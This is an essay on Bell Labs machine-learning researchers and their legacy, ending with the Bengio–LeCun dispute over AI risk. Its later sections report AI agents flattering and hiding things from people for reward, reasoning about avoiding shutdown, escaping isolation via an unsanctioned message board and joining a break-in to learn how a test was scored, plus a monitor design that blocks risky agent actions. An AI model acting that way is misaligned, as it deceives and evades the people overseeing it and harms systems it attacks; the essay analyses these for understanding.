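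Her research has a clearer connection to Bell Labs. She often works with Mehryar Mohri, who headed a department at AT&T Labs and is now a professor at NYU and the leader of Google's Learning Theory Team, according to Google Research's *Mehryar Mohri*. One of their joint papers, listed in dblp's *Mehryar Mohri*, is from 2025 and deals with data in which some classes are rare. If one transaction in a hundred is fraudulent, a program that labels every transaction honest is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. Their method gives each class its own margin, and they prove guarantees for the result.

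In 2026 Cortes and colleagues applied similar margin methods to "deferral", in which a system sends each question to one of several language models, balancing accuracy against cost. According to the abstract on Google Research's *Corinna Cortes* page, such systems tend to favour whichever model is best most often, and the new method corrects this. So the margin, an idea Vapnik brought from Moscow, still contributes to research on language models, partly through one of his Bell Labs co-authors. It is unclear from the papers whether any Google product uses these results.

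### MNIST and competitions

The 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits in Cortes and Vapnik's paper have the same make-up as MNIST, the data set that LeCun, Cortes and Christopher Burges later released. The digits came from NIST, the US standards agency, which had collected tidy ones from Census Bureau employees for training and messier ones from high-school students for testing. A program could therefore fail the test because students write differently, even if it had learned well from the training digits. The Bell Labs researchers mixed the two collections half and half.

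MNIST was small, free and ready to use, and it became the standard first test for a new method. A shared test set prevents misunderstandings. Most of the group's apparent progress on ZIP codes, for example, came from a change of test set.

Guyon spent much of her later career organizing such comparisons. After leaving Bell Labs she worked on medical data, which may have thousands of measurements per patient but only a few dozen patients. With Vapnik and others, she used SVMs to find genes that distinguish cancers. Their program trained an SVM, dropped the genes with the smallest weights, and repeated the process. With so few patients, there is a risk of choosing genes that fit them only by chance.

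Her 2003 competition on choosing variables tested for this directly. The organizers added fake variables to the data and kept the answers to the final test secret. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won with a method that included neural networks, when SVMs were more fashionable. In 2011 Guyon founded ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs machine learning competitions and that she chairs, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *Algorithms that learn and classify*. The BBVA Foundation, which gave her, Schölkopf and Vapnik a joint award in 2020, says ChaLearn's competitions attract thousands of entrants from dozens of countries.

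Critics object that benchmarks and competitions reward narrow gains, and part of their worry is that a small gain can be due to chance. Suppose 100 programs all have a true error rate of 1%. On a test of 10,000 digits, chance typically moves each program's measured error rate by about 0.1 percentage points. If the programs made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would score about 0.75% and look like an improvement. Researchers chose methods by their MNIST scores for decades, so they might have been picking methods that were lucky on that test.

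Chhavi Yadav and Bottou checked this in a 2019 paper, "Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits" (listed in Bottou, *Publications*). The original test set had contained 60,000 digits, of which the group had released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 and tried existing methods on them. The error rates differed slightly from the earlier ones, but the ranking of methods largely stayed the same. They attribute this to everyone having used the same digits. A digit that is hard for all the programs raises all their error rates, so it has little effect on the differences between them.

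Roth (2026), in *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?*, gives a more general explanation that covers both AI agents and human researchers. The strategies they find are simple enough to describe in a few tokens (words or pieces of words). A description that short can't contain the answers to a large test, so a strategy that does well must rely on a real pattern.

Neither result answers the other part of the objection, that a gain can be real and still not matter much. MNIST digits are already cut out and centred, so MNIST scores don't measure finding the amount on a check and splitting it into digits, which were among the hardest parts of the job for the group's check reader. Organizers can reduce this problem by testing something broader. In ChaLearn's later competitions on automated machine learning, entrants submitted programs that had to learn from unseen data sets within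 a time limit and without human help. This rewards methods that work on many problems, though the organizers still choose which ones.

### Testing the reviewers

In 2014 Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the programme of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and ran an experiment to test its selection process. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the experiment. The chairs picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees that worked independently. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

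| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the conference's usual rate would have disagreed on about 36%. Most of the agreement was about rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half, so a second run of the conference would have had a very different programme. Because the number of accepted papers was small, the true overlap could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 64%.

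In their reanalysis, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the reviewers' shared view of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they adjusted for harshness or generosity, the shared view and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation. A simulation with that much subjectivity predicted an overlap of just over 60%, so subjectivity alone could explain most of the inconsistency.

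They also compared the papers' scores with their citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was essentially zero (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers that they could trace to another outlet, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at identifying the best ones. The near-zero correlation is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range.

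The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) again reports that about half the accepted papers would have changed. Growth had not made the process noticeably worse, but the problem remained. Cortes and Lawrence advise against relying so much on top conference papers when judging individual researchers. Their advice also applies to AI companies, to the extent that they hire based on publication records.

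Guyon, who has served with Cortes on the NeurIPS executive board, joined Google Brain in October 2022 and is now a director at Google DeepMind, into which Google merged Brain in 2023. She has also worked on reviewing. In a 2024 study, she and colleagues gave NeurIPS authors a language model that checked their papers against the conference's list of good research practices. More than 70% of those who responded found it useful. The researchers also found that authors could get better marks by inventing justifications, so it was safer to use the tool for helping authors than for judging papers. The study continues her work on evaluation, but it isn't evidence that she has shaped Google's own models.

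### Simard's distorted digits

Simard joined Microsoft in 1998. At Bell Labs he had programmed a computer to allow for small rotations and other changes that don't alter a character's identity when it compared two images, and at Microsoft he built the same knowledge into the training data. In "Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis" (2003), Simard, David Steinkraus and John Platt made distorted copies of the MNIST training digits. Besides shifting and rotating the digits, they gave every pixel a small random displacement, then smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together and each copy looked like the same digit in slightly less steady handwriting.

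Adding distorted copies to the training set cut the error rate of an ordinary two-layer network from 1.6% to 0.7%. A simple convolutional network trained on the copies reached 0.4%. Simard and his co-authors concluded that having the largest possible training set mattered most, followed by using a convolutional network.

Training on large data sets requires fast computers. In 2005 Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Simard trained a two-layer network on a graphics chip, which does many simple calculations in parallel, and reported that it ran more than three times as fast as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Simard trained convolutional networks on a graphics chip, with speed-ups of 3.1 to 4.1 times.

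Chellapilla and his co-authors also rearranged the calculation, which made much of that gain possible without a graphics chip. In the 8 × 8 grid described earlier, the program applies each filter of 25 weights at 64 positions. The researchers copied the 64 patches of the image into the rows of a 64 × 25 table and put the filters into the columns of another. Multiplying the two tables gives every filter's output at once, and programmers had spent decades making such multiplications fast. On an ordinary processor, the rearrangement alone made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast.

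### Did it lead to AlexNet?

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition for recognizing objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two graphics chips. The right answer was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The result persuaded much of the field to return to neural networks.

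The Toronto paper cites Simard's 2003 paper on distorted images as an example of enlarging a training set, and the Toronto team enlarged its own set with altered copies of photographs. It cites neither of the Microsoft papers on graphics chips. Krizhevsky wrote his own code with CUDA, Nvidia's 2007 system for running general calculations on its chips. Simard's team had worked before CUDA and had to express the network's arithmetic as operations for drawing pictures, so there was little code for Krizhevsky to reuse.

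Microsoft's work on graphics chips may have influenced AlexNet indirectly. The Toronto paper cites a 2011 paper by Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland, who trained convolutional networks on graphics chips and knew of the 2006 work. But by then several groups were using these chips, which had become much faster and easier to program, so Microsoft's earlier work probably did not lead to AlexNet. The influence of the rearrangement into tables is easier to trace, since Nvidia's engineers cited the 2006 paper for it when they described cuDNN, their 2014 library for neural networks.

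### Advertisements and machine teaching

Bottou and Simard worked together again at Microsoft, on a 2013 study of the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. The study addresses the counterfactual question of how many clicks there would have been if the system had used different settings.

Old records can be misleading. An advertisement in second place may get more clicks when the one above it is good, because good advertisements tend to appear when people want to buy something. But among pages whose second advertisements are equally good, a better advertisement above may reduce the second one's clicks.

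The study's solution was to vary the settings slightly at random and then reweight the records. For example, a system might use setting A on 900 pages out of 1,000 and get 90 clicks, and use setting B on the other 100 and get 12. To estimate what an even split would have produced without running one, the method gives each A page a weight of 0.5/0.9 and each B page a weight of 0.5/0.1. The weighted total is 50 + 60 = 110 clicks, compared with the 102 that occurred. The method works poorly for settings that the system has rarely tried, because a few pages then get very large weights. Statisticians had used this kind of reweighting for decades, and Bottou and his co-authors showed how to apply it to a system in which advertisers, users and learning programs all react to one another.

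Simard later worked on helping people without machine learning expertise build such systems. "Machine Teaching" (2017), which he wrote with Microsoft colleagues, argued that the shortage of experts had become a bottleneck, and that researchers should try to make the person teaching the program more productive as well as improve the learning algorithm. A cook who wants to find recipes on the web, for example, could label some pages, notice that the program confuses recipes with restaurant reviews, and teach it to recognize a list of ingredients as a separate concept. The paper compared this to programming, where people break a large problem into parts that they can test and reuse.

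People without technical training now get much of this by describing a task to a language model in ordinary words. That supports Simard's view that there was a large unmet demand, but the ability came from models trained on vast amounts of text, not from the teaching tools his group proposed.

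## Bengio and Schölkopf at public institutes, and the dispute with LeCun over AI risk

Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf each worked briefly at Bell Labs and then built large research groups at public institutions, Bengio in Montreal and Schölkopf in Tübingen, Germany. Bengio's group helped develop the methods behind today's language models. Bengio now fears that AI agents could escape human control with catastrophic results. LeCun, who brought him to Bell Labs, dismisses this as science fiction.

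### Bengio's year in Holmdel

While in Toronto, LeCun gave a talk at McGill University in Montreal, where Bengio, then a master's student, asked unusually good questions about neural networks. LeCun told Facebook AI that he "kept an eye on him" and eventually hired him. Bengio first finished a doctorate at McGill and spent a year at MIT. According to his CV (*Main titles and distinctions*), he was a postdoc in Larry Jackel and LeCun's group in 1992–93, working on "learning and vision algorithms". He joined the University of Montreal in September 1993.

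Bengio worked with LeCun on reading whole words written with an electronic pen. A convolutional network scored the possible characters, a statistical model of sequences picked the most likely word, and training adjusted both together. The check reader later used the same idea, and Bengio, by then in Montreal, co-wrote the 1998 paper about it.

Bengio's work on recurrent networks mattered more for language. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward. "Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult" (1994), by Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi, explained why they have trouble connecting distant items. Backpropagation has to pass an error signal back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Over 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves only about 0.5% of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow 117-fold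 and training becomes unstable. Sepp Hochreiter had described the same problem in a German thesis in 1991.

### Words as vectors

LeCun recalls that Bengio started modelling language with neural networks in the mid to late 1990s, while "still collaborating with us at Bell Labs". By then Bengio was a professor in Montreal, where he did the main work with local colleagues. They published it in full in 2003 as "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" and thanked LeCun, Bottou and Hinton for discussions.

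Programs usually predicted the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occurred in a large text, but most possible sequences never occur in the text. One of Bengio's experiments had a vocabulary of 16,383 words, which allows about 4.4 trillion three-word sequences, and a training text of only 800,000 words. Counting also gives a program no way to use a sentence about cats to predict the words in a similar sentence about dogs.

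Bengio and his colleagues gave each word a vector, a list of between 30 and 100 numbers that starts out random. The network looks up the vectors of the preceding few words, joins them together, and computes a score *s* for every word that might come next. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*w*) = exp(*s*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over every word *v* in the vocabulary. If there were only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Backpropagation adjusts the vectors as well as the network's weights. Since "cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, they end up with similar vectors, and what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

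The best version, which averaged the network's predictions with those of a counting model, had a perplexity of 252 on new text, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 252 equally likely words. The best counting model scored 312. On a larger collection of news stories the gap was smaller, 109 against 117, and training took about three weeks on 40 processors, which helps explain why few people switched at the time.

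Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston took up the idea at NEC in 2008. They trained a network on Wikipedia to tell real snippets of text from ones whose middle word they had replaced at random. They then used the same word vectors for several tasks, such as working out who did what to whom in a sentence, where the error rate fell from about 16.5% to 14.3%. Neither belonged to the original Bell Labs group, but both were close to it. Weston had done part of his doctorate at AT&T Labs under Vapnik and had worked in Schölkopf's department. Collobert's doctoral supervisor was Bengio's brother Samy, and Bottou was their colleague at NEC. LeCun recalls that Bengio's work influenced them, and their citation of it supports his account.

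### Attention and the transformer

In 2014 Bengio's laboratory was using recurrent networks for translation. One network encoded the English sentence as a single vector, and another generated the French translation from that vector. The networks translated long sentences poorly because one vector had to hold the whole sentence.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, a visiting student from Germany, worked on a solution with Bengio and Kyunghyun Cho, a postdoc. Their network keeps a separate vector for each English word. Before it writes each French word, it scores every English word for relevance, turns the scores into weights with the softmax, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. With three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first word would get 67% of the weight. The network learns the scoring by backpropagation. This method, called "attention", also gives the error a short path back to each English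 word.

On a standard English–French test, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An established system without neural networks scored higher, at 33.3, mostly because Bahdanau's network had a limited vocabulary. On sentences without unknown words, a version of the network that trained for longer slightly beat the established system.

Eight researchers, almost all employed by Google, introduced the transformer in 2017. They dropped the recurrent network and used attention throughout, so each word in a sentence draws directly on the others. Training can process all the words in a sentence at once, which suits graphics chips. None of the eight came from the Bell Labs group or Bengio's laboratory, but they cited Bahdanau's paper. They also gave the shorter paths between distant words as a reason for their design, citing a 2001 paper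 by Hochreiter, Bengio and others on the difficulty of learning from long sequences.

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun credits Bengio's laboratory with making people "pay attention to attention mechanisms", which seems right. Bell Labs contributed less directly, through Bengio's early work with Simard on long sequences and his continuing contact with LeCun and Bottou. The researchers who took the step that made today's language models possible came from outside Bell Labs.

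### Mila

Bengio founded his laboratory, then called LISA, in 1993 and started with three people. It later became Mila, an institute shared by the University of Montreal, McGill and others, which has 300 researchers, including 15 faculty, according to his CV. In *Q&A with Yoshua Bengio* (Taylor, 2018), he says he was the only person at the university working on neural networks and relied on people he knew from his postdoc years. He also contacted Hinton, who helped him focus on longer-term questions, though Bengio regrets having spread himself too thin by chasing "the idea of the day".

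Bengio encouraged students to start projects with each other and with other professors, and he treated his own grants as a common pool so that nobody had to settle who would pay before working together. He spent some of the money from company contracts on long-term research, though he doubts the companies expected that. This freedom resembles what LeCun admired at Bell Labs, but Bengio doesn't say he got the idea there, and a professor with many students and little money might have come to it anyway.

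Many Mila researchers went to work for companies. Ian Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks as a doctoral student and later worked at Google, OpenAI and Apple. In these systems, one network makes fake images and another tries to spot them. Razvan Pascanu went to DeepMind and Yann Dauphin to Facebook. By the end of 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and DeepMind all had research groups in Montreal.

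### Schölkopf, kernels and causes

Schölkopf was a doctoral student in Germany when he visited Bell Labs to work with Vapnik. In 1995 he, Christopher Burges and Vapnik trained three support vector machines (SVMs) with different kernels on handwritten digits. Each used only about 4% of the examples as support vectors, and the three sets largely overlapped. This suggested that which examples are hard to classify depends more on the data than on the method. They then made shifted copies of only the support vectors and trained again, which cut the error rate on the ZIP-code digits from 4.0% to 3.2%. This was an easy way to give the SVM some of the information about images that is built into convolutional networks.

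Schölkopf's thesis won a German prize, and he spent the following years showing other uses for kernels. Any method that needs only dot products can use a kernel. For example, a kernel can test whether two sets of measurements come from the same source. Suppose one set is −2 and 2 and the other is 0 and 0. Both average 0, so their averages can't distinguish them. The kernel (*uv* + 1)² averages 17 over pairs within the first set, 1 within the second and 1 between them. The test statistic is 17 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 16, and it would be 0 for identical sets. Schölkopf, Arthur Gretton and others worked out how large the statistic has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

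Schölkopf worked briefly at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge and at a start-up in New York. In 2001 the Max Planck Society, which runs Germany's publicly funded basic research institutes, gave him a department in Tübingen. He became a founding director of the society's Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2011.

Much of Schölkopf's later research is about cause and effect. For example, high places are colder because of their altitude, but heating a mountain village doesn't change its altitude. Someone who learns how altitude affects temperature from weather stations in Germany can use the same rule in Switzerland. A rule for guessing altitude from temperature is less likely to work in both countries, because it also depends on how many of the stations are on mountains. He expects programs that learn causal rules to work better in new conditions.

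Finding the causal direction from data alone is difficult. One method fits a curve that predicts B from A, checks whether the leftover errors are unrelated to A, and then repeats this the other way round. If the errors are unrelated in only one direction, the method takes that as the causal one. Joris Mooij, Schölkopf and others tested this on 100 real pairs of variables in a 2016 paper. It was right for about 63% of them, give or take 10 percentage points, when guessing would get 50%. Schölkopf and Bengio later worked together on a harder version, in which the program must first discover the relevant variables. LeCun has a similar aim with his world models, which predict the result of an action.

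In 2018 Schölkopf helped found ELLIS, a network of European machine learning laboratories that now has more than 40 sites. Its founders worried that Europe was losing its best researchers to American companies and universities. They based the network partly on a Canadian research programme that Hinton had started and LeCun and Bengio then directed.

Schölkopf has also worked part-time for Amazon, which opened a research centre near his institute. Among his former doctoral students, Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI, and Shixiang Gu worked at Google and OpenAI. These moves are weaker evidence of influence than the series of papers from Montreal, and it is hard to identify a part of a current language model that came from Tübingen.

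He has also done some work on AI safety. In a 2025 study, "Corrupted by Reasoning", he and colleagues had language models play a game in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund, but each player does better by holding back. Some ordinary models cooperated well, while models trained to reason at length often held back. A game is very different from a real deployment, but the result is a reason not to assume that better reasoning makes agents behave better.

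### Bengio's case

Bengio says that for years he didn't take the risks of AI seriously because he didn't want to believe his life's work could do harm. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. In October 2026 he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the researchers he had trained and "the ones who trained on my work". He doesn't condemn those who stay, but he thinks safety teams inside the companies are not slowing the race enough.

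His main worry is about agents, AI systems that act on their own. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) traces their misbehaviour to training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. Trial-and-error training then makes whatever earns a reward more likely. Since people reward what they approve of, a model can do well by flattering them or hiding things from them. An agent with almost any goal also has a reason to stay in operation and gain control over its surroundings, because both help it succeed. Bengio stresses that saying an AI "tries" to do something is shorthand and that his argument doesn't require consciousness. He expects more capable agents to be better at finding such strategies, so the problem should get worse unless developers change how they train agents.

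He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. About 100 experts contribute, and Schölkopf was a senior adviser to the first full edition in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence and leaves policy to governments. Bengio himself calls for treaties and for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

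Bengio's technical answer to AI risk is "Scientist AI", which he is developing at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. He launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Canada and Germany have since committed CAN$300 million (a little over US$200 million).

A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would weigh different explanations of the data and answer questions with probabilities. Suppose it is monitoring an AI agent that requests permission to run a program. The monitor assigns a 90% probability to the program being a harmless backup and 10% to it copying private files. If copying the files would carry a 30% chance of serious harm, the total risk is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. If the limit is 1%, the monitor blocks the program. A system that used only the most likely explanation would let it run.

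In an interview with Wiblin in May 2026, Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding agents and said he could have explained better how a predictor without goals helps meet that demand. In the short term, he wants companies to use the predictor to check the actions of agents they can't trust. For an agent that takes many actions, the limit on each action's risk of serious harm would have to be very strict. If the limit were one in a million, an agent taking a million actions a day at that limit would cause an average of one serious harm a day.

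### LeCun's reply

LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, "super toxic", and called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded". In his view, executives who warn that AI could kill everyone frighten the public and harm their own industry. Bengio criticizes the same executives for doing too little about the danger they warn of.

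Eleven days later in Seoul, LeCun explained his view more fully. According to the Korean report *Yann LeCun: 'AI ruling humanity is science fiction'* (Park, 2026), he said that today's AI isn't clever enough to control people and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces existing knowledge. He expects gradual progress across many fields, with no sudden appearance of an all-powerful machine. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

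But LeCun considers language models "intrinsically unsafe", according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* (2026), although in Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. The two statements are hard to reconcile because, by his own argument, developers can never train a model on every unusual question, and someone looking for a dangerous answer can keep trying questions it wasn't trained on.

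LeCun would rather build safety into how a system chooses its actions. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, he set out the aim of systems that can plan "yet are steerable and safe". Such a system uses its world model to compare plans and picks the one with the lowest total cost. Some of the costs measure how far it is from finishing its task, and others are guardrails. For example, a kitchen robot carrying a knife might have a choice between a direct route that takes 10 seconds but passes close to a child and a detour that takes 15. If each second adds 1 to the cost and carrying a knife near a person adds 100, the direct route totals 110 and the detour 15, so the robot takes the detour. Because the guardrail applies to every plan, the robot doesn't need separate training for each kitchen.

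### Where they disagree

Bengio's best objection to this design is that it is still an agent with goals. The robot avoids the child only if its designers have described the danger correctly and its world model predicts it. A better planner will also be better at finding plans that satisfy the guardrails as written and still do harm. Bengio and LeCun had a version of this argument on Facebook in 2019. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had pointed out that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Bengio asked LeCun for his answer, and LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

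That answer depends on competent builders. Yet LeCun, who blames poor containment for the Hugging Face break-in, told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If leading companies can't contain today's agents, it is hard to be confident that they will write good guardrails for much more capable ones. The comparison with jets also has a weakness. Aviation became safe partly because engineers studied crashes and fixed their causes, which would be impossible after an AI accident that left no one alive. Bengio told 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable.

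LeCun's strongest point against Bengio is that agents misbehaving in a test is a long way from human extinction. The independent evaluator METR investigated the break-in in August 2026 and reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, which fits Bengio's account of reward-seeking better than LeCun's statement that the agents did exactly what they were asked. The findings also fit LeCun's view that better containment would have stopped the agents, and they don't show that agents could defeat a serious effort to shut them down. Bengio's argument that they could relies on extrapolating to more capable systems.

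LeCun also worries about who would control AI if governments restricted it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that control of closed systems by a few companies is a bigger danger than everything else (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, 2024). At a Paris conference in 2026, he compared people who would block open models to those who resisted the printing press, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* (2026). His concern about power is reasonable, and Bengio wants democratic safeguards and a non-profit laboratory partly because he shares some of it. But the comparison with printing is incomplete because AI can do more than spread knowledge. It can also break into computers, and developers can't take back a model's weights after releasing them.

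Bengio changed his mind about AI risk in response to ChatGPT, almost thirty years after he left Bell Labs, while LeCun saw the same evidence and didn't. Their time together at Bell Labs therefore doesn't explain their views. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes a talk in which LeCun said that machines might reach human level within five to ten years, so they don't disagree simply because he thinks powerful AI is far off. Both men also have a stake in being right, since LeCun is building a company on his alternative to language models and Bengio is raising billions for his own.

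Bengio's and LeCun's technical plans have much in common. Both want a system that predicts the consequences of an action before anyone carries it out, and both think today's language models are a poor basis for safety. LeCun would give that system a task and rely on its built-in guardrails. Bengio would keep the predictor free of goals and use it to check a separate agent, so that the predictor has no goal that approving an unsafe plan would serve.
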